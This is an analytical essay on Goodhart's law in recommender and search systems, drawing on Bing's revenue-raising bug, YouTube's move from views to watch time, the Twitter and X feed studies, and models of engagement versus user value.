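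The user's requests don't simply reflect the intrinsic preference, because past items pull on them. At round t the user aims for

(α × 0.2 + the sum of all items so far) / (α + t)

The weight of a person's own taste is α, which is 5 for the real user but 50 in the engineers' measure. The measure therefore badly underestimates how much people get used to what they have seen. After ten rounds, the real user's own taste accounts for a third of what they ask for, whereas it would account for five sixths if α were 50.

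El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 random values of ω and scored each one on the measure, using the engineers' α, and on the goal, using the real α. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The best value for the goal was ω = 0.31, which scored 56,539 on the goal. The best value for the measure was fairly close, at ω = 0.19, and scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal. An engineer who trusted the correlation and deployed the algorithm that scored highest on the measure would have lost more than 98 per cent of the achievable benefit.

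The size of that loss owes something to the scoring formula. Each round contributes 1 / (0.00001 + d²), where d is the distance between the item and what the user currently wants. A perfect match earns 100,000 points and a miss of 0.1 earns about 100, so a single near-perfect round could supply most of the winning total. The formula also rewards closeness to the swayed preference, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang introduce satisfaction as closeness to the intrinsic one. Even the "true" goal in this simulation therefore gives an algorithm credit for satisfying a wish that its own recommendations helped to create. (Whether real recommenders change people's preferences is a separate question, which a simulation can't answer.)

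El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that their example only suggests that one can't rule out dangerous over-optimisation, especially where there are feedback loops, and that it isn't compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. They also concede that their theorems don't cover deployed algorithms in which goal and error are probably dependent, and they call their discussion of such cases somewhat speculative. They still conclude that a mere correlation between a measure and a goal is weak evidence that maximising the measure is safe, and even a single counterexample is enough to support this.

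### Publishers who adapt to the ranking

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when the people who supply content adapt to the ranking. In each of 20 rounds, an AI model ranked the pages competing for a query. A statistical program then picked the five features, such as length or citation density, that best distinguished the top tenth of pages from the rest. A second AI model rewrote a random selection of the lower-ranked pages, about 29 per cent on average, to resemble the top tenth on those features. Every five rounds, a third model judged how accurate, complete and useful the pages were.

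Gao and colleagues ran this experiment for six kinds of content, including shopping, news and general web pages. In all six, resembling the winners became a weaker sign of quality. For web pages, its correlation with quality fell from 0.20 to about 0.10. As a check, they had pages in three of the six rewritten towards randomly chosen features instead. The correlation then fell much less or not at all, so rewriting by itself doesn't explain the result.

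But the correlation stayed positive everywhere, and the pages didn't generally get worse. Average quality barely changed for several kinds of content and rose for shopping. So a measure can lose much of its information without the outcome it is meant to track getting worse. The simulation was also more constrained than real publishing in one respect, because the rewriting model was instructed to preserve facts and invent nothing, and real publishers have no such instructions.

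### What better prediction can cure

The variants of Goodhart's law give a simple test for a recommender that serves people badly, which is whether the problem would go away if the system could predict their behaviour perfectly.

More click data would mostly fix errors in guessing people's interests. In the earlier example of choosing from 100 items, suppose that an item's clicks depend on V + A, where V is its value and A is appeal that brings no value. The system has only a noisy forecast of the clicks, V + A + N. If all three terms are independent and normal with variance 1, the item with the highest forecast has an average value of about 1.45. Perfect prediction removes N and raises this to 1.77. But A remains, so to reach the 2.51 it would get by choosing on value alone, the system would need evidence about value from a source other than clicks.

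In the extremal case, whether better prediction helps depends on what the system predicts. If the engineers asked people who search for headaches 80 times in a night how they felt after reading the articles, they could learn where the old relation breaks down and correct the system. Demski and Garrabrant compare the extremal variant to extrapolation, and data from the far end of the range would let the engineers estimate the relation there instead of extrapolating. Better forecasts of clicks alone would make things worse, as with the alarming headlines about multiple sclerosis.

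Even perfect prediction does not prevent the causal variant. The service that added suggested recipe searches could predict every tap correctly, and its engineers still would not know that people enjoy cooking no more than before. To find out, they would have to show the suggestions to some people and not to others, and measure enjoyment separately from searches. If they used better predictions to choose the suggestions people were most likely to tap, the number of recipe searches would become an even worse measure of interest in cooking.

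Better click prediction also gives publishers more reason to manipulate rankings. Suppose a publisher finds a misleading headline that draws 10 per cent more clicks. A crude ranking system may never detect the difference, in which case the publisher gains little. An accurate system will move the story up the page within hours, and every other publisher can then see what worked.

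## What happened when search and video services optimised behaviour?

Bing and YouTube each found that a metric they wanted to raise could go up because people weren't finding what they were looking for. Bing discovered this by accident, while YouTube discovered it after its engineers had spent some time raising the metric and uploaders had begun to profit from it. Both companies then changed what they measured.

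### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Search companies try out changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a service and compare their behaviour. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent.

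The main long-term goals of Bing's executives included revenue per search and query share, which is Bing's portion of all search engine queries. Many projects at Bing had incentives to increase these two measures.

People who got bad results made more queries because they had to search again. They also clicked more advertisements, because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money for a while, until its customers go elsewhere. They point out that if the short-term numbers were a fair guide to the long-term goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

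To find a better measure, they split the monthly total into three parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

As before, a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 Bing users each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A worse ranking raises queries per session to 2.2, and the total rises by 10 per cent to 22,000. If people later get fed up and cut back to nine sessions, the total falls to 19,800, below the original 20,000. An A/B test that ended before they cut back would record only the rise.

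The first part, users per month, doesn't help in judging an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. A fall in the second, queries per session, may mean that people found their answers sooner or that they gave up, so Kohavi and colleagues would try to reduce it only if people still completed their tasks, which is hard to observe. Bing therefore made the remaining part, sessions per user, a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

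This measure assumes that a better experience will also bring in new users, which an A/B test can't check, and that people return because the service did them good. The second assumption is plausible for someone who wants a train time and can see at once whether the answer is right, but much less so for someone who keeps looking up a disease that frightens her, even though she would appear on this measure to be one of Bing's most satisfied users.

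### Does bad search drive people away?

Researchers at Microsoft had already run an experiment that bears on the first half of this reasoning, that people come back less when results are poor. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, gave one group of users on a large, unnamed search engine an older, inferior ranking for 47 days in early 2011. The two groups in the experiment had about 2.2 million people in total.

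For the first three days, sessions per user went up in the group with worse results. They then declined, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. On the first day, queries per session were already more than 2 per cent higher than in the other group, and people were less likely to click a result and stay on it for over 30 seconds.

Across the whole group, people with the worse ranking used the search engine on only about 0.3 per cent fewer days and were no more likely to abandon it. One reason is that the worse ranking often left the top three results unchanged, and most people look no further. Song and colleagues therefore looked at about 5,000 people in each group who had made at least one of roughly 450 badly affected searches, and had first done so after the third week. Among those who saw the bad results, sessions per user fell by 5 per cent within days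 and by 20 per cent at the worst point.

These people also changed what they searched for. They made up to 40 per cent more navigational searches, such as "facebook", where the person already knows which site they want. Their click-through rate (the share of queries that led to a click) fell at first and then returned to about normal, because these easy searches nearly always produce a click. People had probably just stopped trusting the search engine with difficult questions, but an engineer watching only clicks might have thought the problem had gone away.

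Sessions per user did eventually respond to a known drop in quality, unlike queries or revenue in Bing's test, but so slowly that a one-week test could have missed the damage. Song and colleagues also tried to predict whether a person would search more or less in the following week. Predictions from the person's past number of sessions were little better than chance, while a model that also used clicks, failed queries and similar signs was right 72 per cent of the time. This suggests using those signs as an early warning, but the recovery in clicks shows that they are poor goals.

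Bing's bug is mainly an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. People who like Bing may well search more, but a change can make people search more without making them like Bing. Nobody introduced the bug to raise the numbers, so optimisation didn't cause the damage. But Bing would have kept the bug if it had kept every change that raised queries and revenue. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved their target metric, and a team used to that success rate might have found a 30 per cent rise in revenue hard to turn down.

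### Views and the "reply girls"

YouTube went further than Bing by building software to raise this kind of metric. Cristos Goodrow took charge of the company's search and recommendation system in early 2011. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), he recalled that his team put video views above everything else at the time. The engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views surged.

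The rise in views looked like a success until the team studied what viewers were doing. Many were moving quickly from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a recent boxing match might click on a picture of a spectacular punch, find a man in his living room talking about it, and try another video. The system counted a view each time, even though the viewer hadn't found the footage. Bing's query count had risen in a similar way, because users who couldn't find what they wanted searched again.

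Some uploaders produced such clicks on purpose. The best known were the "reply girls", roughly a dozen young women who posted videos as responses to popular ones. According to Eördögh's *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls*, the women appeared in low-cut tops in their thumbnails and chose tags that led YouTube to list their videos beside the popular ones. Most viewers left within seconds, once they realised that the video had little to do with the original, but by then they had added a view.

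Views brought in advertising money. *YouTube's traffic still affected by the Reply Girls*, a follow-up article by Eördögh, cites unnamed sources who put the women's earnings at between a few thousand dollars and $10,000 a month. It also cites a report by the website Gawker that YouTube counted a dislike as a form of comment, so viewers who tried to complain about a video may have raised its ranking.

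This is the adversarial variant, specifically a cobra effect, since YouTube was paying for what it got too much of. But the reply girls were only part of the problem. YouTube's software favoured whatever people would click, so it would have favoured the man in his living room even if he had meant no harm by his thumbnail. Goodrow told WNYC Studios in 2012 that the change his team then made was not just a reaction to the reply girls, and that they had been working on it since the previous year.

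### The switch to watch time

On 12 March 2012, YouTube announced in a blog post, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, that its recommendations would now give most weight to engagement, particularly the time people spent watching, though it would still consider clicks. The post compared the old method to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped past it. Some later essays date the change to 2016, perhaps because YouTube revised its recommendations again that year.

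Daily views fell by about 20 per cent when the change took effect in the middle of the month. Goodrow told Business Insider that he had swung between pride and something like panic until he saw from the data that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising. Some uploaders rang YouTube to say the site must be broken. One complained that he had given up his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

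The change did hurt the reply girls. Alejandra Gaitan, the most prominent of them, told Eördögh that her replies now stayed in the list of related videos for one to five hours, down from a day or two. Her views dropped from hundreds of thousands to about a thousand at best. Other people's traffic also changed. Kaleb Nation, who had nothing to do with the replies, reported losing at least 15 per cent of his, while Joe Penna gained 15 per cent. YouTube eventually removed video responses altogether. Dunn, in *YouTube puts an end to the ‘reply girls’ reign of spam*, reports that the problem had eased by then but not disappeared, and that many people who had used the feature honestly were annoyed to lose it.

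YouTube wrote in a blog post that August that when people watched more, it was a signal that they were happier with what they had found. The system therefore favoured videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched afterwards. YouTube reported that viewing time had risen immediately, but gave no figure. In October it extended the method to search results and again summed up the effect as "less clicking, more watching".

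Outside figures from 2012 only partly agree. Softpedia reported that the average time spent on each video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, but that total time on the site had fallen. It also reported that views had been falling since January, two months before the March change. However, VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* cites an analyst who found that time per viewer had increased over the year.

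Even if YouTube's account is right, a rise in watch time is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because YouTube had started to optimise it. The steady number of visitors is somewhat better evidence, but as Song and colleagues found, people can be slow to leave. YouTube has not described an experiment like theirs, in which it deliberately made recommendations worse and checked whether watch time fell.

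There is still a good case that watch time was an improvement on clicks, because a misleading thumbnail can't easily hold someone's attention for long. Goodrow told WNYC Studios that ranking by clicks was like recommending the camera that most customers buy, whereas the new system was more like asking customers afterwards how much they liked the camera. That comparison is too generous, because watch time is closer to recording how long customers use the camera, and they may spend a long time on it because the settings are confusing rather than because they like it.

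Uploaders also started adapting to the new measure within months. In the August post, YouTube said that some were shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others were lengthening them to collect more minutes. It warned that both tactics could backfire because neither would necessarily lengthen a viewing session, but uploaders still had the same reason to look for a tactic that would.

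Watch time also suited YouTube's advertising business. The company aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, and MarTech's *YouTube viewers now consuming 1B hours of video content a day* reports that it met the target on time. When Goodrow announced this in 2017, he still described watch time as a better way than views to tell whether someone had really enjoyed a video (The Drum, 2017).

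### Satisfaction and "quality watch time"

Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that critics inside and outside the company disagreed, saying the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A YouTube spokeswoman told them that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

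Bergen and Shaw also reported, citing unnamed people familiar with YouTube's plans, that the company had introduced two new internal measures in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. These measures reportedly influenced search results, advertising and payments to uploaders as well as recommendations, but YouTube hadn't yet settled how quality watch time would work. The company declined to comment on either measure and said only that it used many metrics.

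Two years later, Goodrow described a measure that sounds similar, although YouTube hasn't said they are the same. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people don't answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings, and it checks the predictions against real answers left out of the training. Goodrow explained the change by saying that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and that YouTube didn't want viewers to regret their time.

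Suppose a man watches prank videos for an hour one night and would give them two stars, then watches a cooking lesson for 20 minutes the next night and would give it five. The pranks get three times the lesson's score under watch time but zero under valued watchtime. Valued watchtime can therefore show that he valued the lesson more, which no record of clicks or minutes would reveal. It still depends on who answers the survey, and for everyone else it is a prediction, which the ranking system may learn to exploit too.

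Surveys can also fail in ways that watch time doesn't. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that viewer feedback couldn't identify extremist videos, because the people who watch them tend to like them. Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike on its five latest videos. Viewers also sometimes organise to sabotage a video, and in December 2018 crowds of them disliked YouTube's own review of the year. Goodrow accepted part of Lewis's point, writing that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube doesn't want to recommend such videos. For news and similar subjects, YouTube lets ratings by human evaluators override the other signals, so the system now serves a goal beyond the viewer's own judgement of a video.

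YouTube's figures complicate the criticism of watch time. Goodrow wrote that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. If that is right, the lurid videos were reducing the watch time YouTube wanted to increase. Part of the problem may then have been that the system evaluated videos over too short a period, as in the first days of the degraded search experiment. But the figure comes from the company, covers only one class of videos, and doesn't measure whether the remaining watch time was well spent.

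### What YouTube says it optimises now

Goodrow testified in February 2026 in a Los Angeles trial over whether Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman through addictive design. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he told the jury, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. He said the aim was to give people the most value. The woman's lawyer showed him company documents describing engagement as a priority and pressed him about the billion-hour target. Given that target, his statement is hard to accept as a description of the years before 2016, unless he meant that YouTube was then using time as its best estimate of value.

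The jury found both companies liable. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. YouTube has since appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerns harm from the design of the services, so it doesn't show how well any of YouTube's measures tracks what viewers value.

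YouTube's most recent account comes from an interview with Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, which the company published on 1 September 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, Beaupré said the system aims for long-term user value, which YouTube judges by whether people return and feel that the service delivered. He said no single metric was a good indicator of value. Click-through rate mostly shows whether a thumbnail and an idea appeal to people, and watch time can mislead because a viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Surveys help to distinguish satisfaction from time spent, and the weight of each signal varies with the person, the moment and the device. For instance, time spent may reveal more than a like on a television but less on a phone, where pressing the like button is easier.

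Using several measures should make the system harder to game, since a trick that attracts clicks may do badly in surveys. It also makes the system harder to check. PPC Land points out that Beaupré gave almost no supporting data and that the interviewer worked for YouTube, which also owned the channel. YouTube also still uses watch time. In December 2025 it gave uploaders a tool that tests alternative titles for a video and picks the one with the most watch time per showing. An uploader who uses it is optimising much the same quantity that YouTube adopted in 2012, whatever the recommender does with the video afterwards.

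YouTube judges value partly by whether people return, which is close to Bing's measure of sessions per user. The measure suits a search engine better, because someone with a question can usually tell whether they got an answer and can try a competitor if they didn't. Someone who opens YouTube every night may be glad they do, or may do it out of habit and wish they didn't, and the number of visits is the same in both cases.

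## Do people want what their behaviour predicts?

People often want what their behaviour predicts, but this depends on what a system shows them and which behaviour it counts. A service that treats clicks, time spent or return visits as signs of what people want relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The alternative is stated preference, what people say they want when asked.

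### The case for trusting choices

Economists have usually trusted people's choices over their answers, because choosing normally means giving something up, which makes it hard to fake. A man can easily tell a survey that he loves opera when he doesn't, but if he spends £600 a year on tickets, he almost certainly likes it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, think recommenders should probably give more weight to stated preferences, but they acknowledge that answers may not predict behaviour and that the survey itself can sway them, as when people say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Many people asked to choose between a documentary and a talent show would name the documentary, so a service that relied on their answers might recommend films they wouldn't finish.

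This defence is strongest for choices that take a lot of money, time or effort, but recommenders mostly record choices that take little. A click takes a second and commits the person to nothing. When the next video plays automatically, the person can keep watching without doing anything.

Even a choice that takes a lot of time or money shows only what someone expected to like. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) gives the example of a diner who sits in traffic to reach a highly rated restaurant across town and leaves wishing she had gone to a café nearby. In a log of her movements, the trip would look like a success. The paper also mentions temptation, habit and people's tendency to settle for something good enough when they have too much to think about.

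### Two selves and one feed

Suppose a guest at a party absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. Her host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, so she empties it again, although she had been hoping he would take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to argue that a service that infers people's wishes from their behaviour, as the host does, can make them worse off even if its owners care only about their welfare.

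Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share one feed. Items arrive one at a time. If an item hooks the impulsive self, the person moves straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed in the first place, knowing how the impulsive self tends to behave. Four quantities determine what happens:

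- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as it still wants more.
- W is what the person could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call its moreishness.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the person still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The average number of extra items is p + p² + p³ and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p), and each one wastes time worth W. This gives two formulas:

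value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the person stays away and the length is zero.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items. The table shows what happens if engineers make the feed more moreish and change nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value per visit |
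|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The engineers see only the middle column. Each change seems to please people more than the one before, until they suddenly stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. In this example, visits are longest when p is 10/11, at which point the person looks at 15 items and gets no net value from them.

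A longer visit can also be more valuable. If the engineers had left p at 0 and raised q from 0.8 to 0.9, visits would have grown from five items to ten and their value would have doubled from 10 to 20. Raising p to about 0.83 also produces visits of ten items, but lowers their value from 10 to 5.

Moreishness isn't always harmful either, because gripping content may also be better. Suppose an item's value is 3 + p, so it rises with moreishness. The value of a visit then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and visits last just over six items. Beyond that, visits keep getting longer, up to nearly 20 items, while their value falls to zero. An engineer who checked early on would see engagement and value rising together.

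Engagement can mislead even when the impulsive self plays no part. Someone who needs to fix a tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. Suppose the short video has v = 3 and q = 0.8, and the padded series has v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. People then watch twice as many items with the series, but it is worth half as much to them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, the more engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span with less value per item.

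It follows that optimising engagement is nearly harmless when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness never exceeds α, and every item's average value is within β of some figure v₀, the loss from maximising engagement is at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the length of a visit to the best possible feed. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2 out of a possible 10. With α = 0.9, the formula allows a loss of 29, which guarantees nothing. In a poster on the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views may well be the best one, whereas clickbait can get many views and have little value.

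The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is open to dispute. Someone who plans to watch documentaries, watches action films instead and is glad of it afterwards may have misjudged her own taste. The model also assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth. If they underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep opening a feed that does them no good. Return visits, which Bing and YouTube both treat as a sign of satisfaction, would not reveal this.

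### How popular items can hide what a few people love

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who have no impulsive self and always pick whatever they value most at that moment. Ranking by engagement still fails some of them, because it counts how often people choose something, not how much they value it.

In this model, a service shows each person two items per round, and the person picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average, and picking neither is worth 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few. If one user in 1,000 values them at 999, their average value across all users is zero. Each item's value also varies randomly, so people occasionally pick something they would normally pass over.

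When both items are popular, people choose one of them 84 per cent of the time. If the service swaps one for a niche item, the rate drops to 76 per cent for the 999 ordinary users and rises to almost 100 per cent for the fan. Her increase is smaller than their combined decrease, so a service that maximises engagement shows everyone only popular items. The service can never identify the fan from her record, because she picks popular items as often as anyone else.

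Besbes and colleagues propose first showing everyone one popular item and one niche item. The service keeps showing such pairs as long as the evidence suggests the person may be a fan of the niche. When fans are rare and very keen, a single choice of anything but the niche item rules someone out, and about 91 per cent of ordinary users see only popular items after the first round.

The table compares this policy with showing only popular items, in the limiting case where fans are extremely rare. The discount factor is the weight the service gives each round relative to the one before. At 0, the service considers only the present round, and close to 1, it also gives substantial weight to rounds far in the future.

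| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service therefore loses almost no engagement and raises average value by half. All of the gain goes to the fans. Ordinary users lose a little during the trial, because a mixed pair is worth about 1.41 to them and a popular pair about 1.86. The gain stays large no matter how few fans there are, because the model assumes that fans of a rarer niche love it more. It would be much smaller if no video could be worth 999 times as much as an ordinary popular one.

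The conflict between engagement and value also disappears if the niche is big enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model's formulas imply that mixed pairs also get more engagement once about one user in 160 is a fan, because the fans then pick something in every round. A service that ranks by immediate engagement could therefore lose both engagement and value.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated a service that isn't given any of these values in advance. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds, then shows only the type that the person picked more often. When few people cared for the niche, this also raised value considerably, and a service that gave enough weight to future engagement lost very little engagement. The model has only one niche, though, and its users never get bored or change their minds. A real catalogue has thousands of niches, and trying each of them on everyone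 would take far more than a round or two.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Both models show that engagement and value can diverge. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether they do, using data from 806 American users of Twitter (now X). Twitter ranked tweets by predicting behaviour such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person, covering the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

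Each person then saw all these tweets in random order, which made it hard to favour one feed over the other. They answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

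| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

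Overall, people preferred the tweets that Twitter had chosen for them, which gives revealed preference some support. But the difference was tiny, even though Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, people slightly preferred the most recent ones. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random political tweet from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one from the ranked feed about 55 times in 100.

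A defender of revealed preference could reply that people enjoy a political fight and don't like to admit it. The survey can't rule this out, although respondents also said the ranked political tweets made them angrier, which fits with not wanting more of them. Some of the gap may also exist because Twitter guessed some people's political interests wrongly. People rated the tweets in a survey and not while using Twitter, so the study doesn't show which of the unwanted tweets they would have engaged with.

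Milli and colleagues next tried ranking by stated preference. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

However, the feed based on what people said they wanted became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. It became less hostile mainly by dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want could therefore give them a more one-sided feed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they avoided this effect and reduced hostility much further. They point out that they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and that Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. People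 might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if more were available.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The study also compared the feeds at a single moment, so it couldn't detect any effect of the ranking on what people post or whom they follow.

### Would more behavioural data close the gap?

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that systems optimise for predictable behaviour, which systematically differs from the human goals their predictions are meant to serve. She calls this functional misalignment and attributes it to three causes. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems learn mostly from them. Feedback loops then turn these reactions into new training data, and across millions of users the effects add up to social problems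 such as polarisation. She argues that longer histories and finer tracking don't help, because "accumulating more of the wrong signal does not produce the right answer".

Lerman presents no new data, but her claim can be tested with the model of two selves. With v at 3 and W at 1, visits average 14 items both in a feed where q is 0.9 and p is 0.8 and in one where these two numbers are swapped, but a visit is worth 16 in the first feed and only 1 in the second. The length of a visit depends on two random waits, one set by q and the other by p, so swapping the numbers leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged. Lerman is therefore right about this kind of data, because even the lengths of a billion visits would not show which feed a service was running.

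A different kind of behaviour, people's response to better alternatives, would reveal the answer. If the alternatives to the feed became 10 per cent more attractive, people would abandon the second feed, because a visit would leave them slightly worse off, but they would keep using the first, where a visit would still be worth more than 14. Similarly, the service in Besbes and colleagues' model finds its niche fans by offering people a new choice, without asking them any questions.

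Evidence from X also suggests that some behaviour is more informative than the rest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. It used an AI model to label the posts in their feeds with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared the labels with the users' stated values. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) but slight for Republicans (−0.04), whose figure was slightly positive when the study was repeated.

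Epstein and colleagues also found that the values in posts people liked or reposted matched their own fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement recorded, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies pull the ranking away from people's values, engineers could narrow the gap by changing how they weight behaviour they already record.

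That explanation is unproven. It rests on 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it needs a causal test. A person's general values are also an imperfect guide to what they want to read, since someone who cares deeply about nature may not want a feed full of burning forests.

Lerman's claim therefore holds for more data of the same reactive kind, and her wording mostly limits it to that. It is too strong as a claim about all behavioural data. Longer histories can also correct inference errors, but in the earlier example of choosing from a hundred items, even perfect click prediction recovered only part of the lost value.

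### From a social feed to a search history

These results may not carry over to search history, because people don't type a request before seeing each tweet. A query is partly a stated preference, since the person puts into words what they want, at least for the next few minutes. Typing it takes some effort, and many searches don't tempt people to keep going. Someone who looks up a train time, for example, gets the answer and leaves. Searches can also reveal niche interests, such as hurdy-gurdy repair, that a service might never detect by showing people popular videos.

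The click that follows a query is more like a click in a feed than the query is. The woman who looked up multiple sclerosis for her friend chose deliberately when she typed the query, but she was probably reacting when she clicked the headline about a tingling hand, and her search history contains both actions. Queries plausibly reflect people's considered wishes better than clicks on results do, much as likes on X seem to reflect them better than replies do. This is a guess, because neither Milli and colleagues nor Epstein and colleagues studied searches.

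The size of the effects doesn't carry over either. The figure of −0.18 describes political tweets on one American social network in one month, compared with a chronological feed, and ordinary web search has no such baseline. But average satisfaction could still hide problems in a service that draws on search history, as it would have on Twitter, where the ranking did slightly better than the chronological feed on average but worse on political tweets. A service that uses search history could do well with recipes and football and still do badly with illness.

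Researchers could adapt Milli and colleagues' method to find out whether people want what their searches predict. They would collect the items that a service picks because of someone's past searches, mix them with items it would have picked without those searches, and ask the person which they want more of. They would also need to ask why the person made each search and whether they would click each item if it appeared. The answers would help to distinguish items picked because of a wrong inference from items that people would click and regret.

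## How much does personalisation change what people see, and do they gain?

The main audit of web search found that personalisation changed one or two results on a page of ten, mostly because of the person's location and hardly at all because of their past searches. Feeds have no query to limit them, and their ranking can change what people see a good deal more. Studies find that people click and watch more when software ranks items for them individually, but most of these studies don't measure whether anyone is better off.

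The best-known claim that personalisation hides things from people comes from *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by the American activist Eli Pariser. He warned that software would show people what it predicted they would want and hide other results, perhaps important ones. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues recount one of his examples in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017). During the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square", the centre of the protests in Cairo, got news reports about the protests, while others got links to travel agencies.

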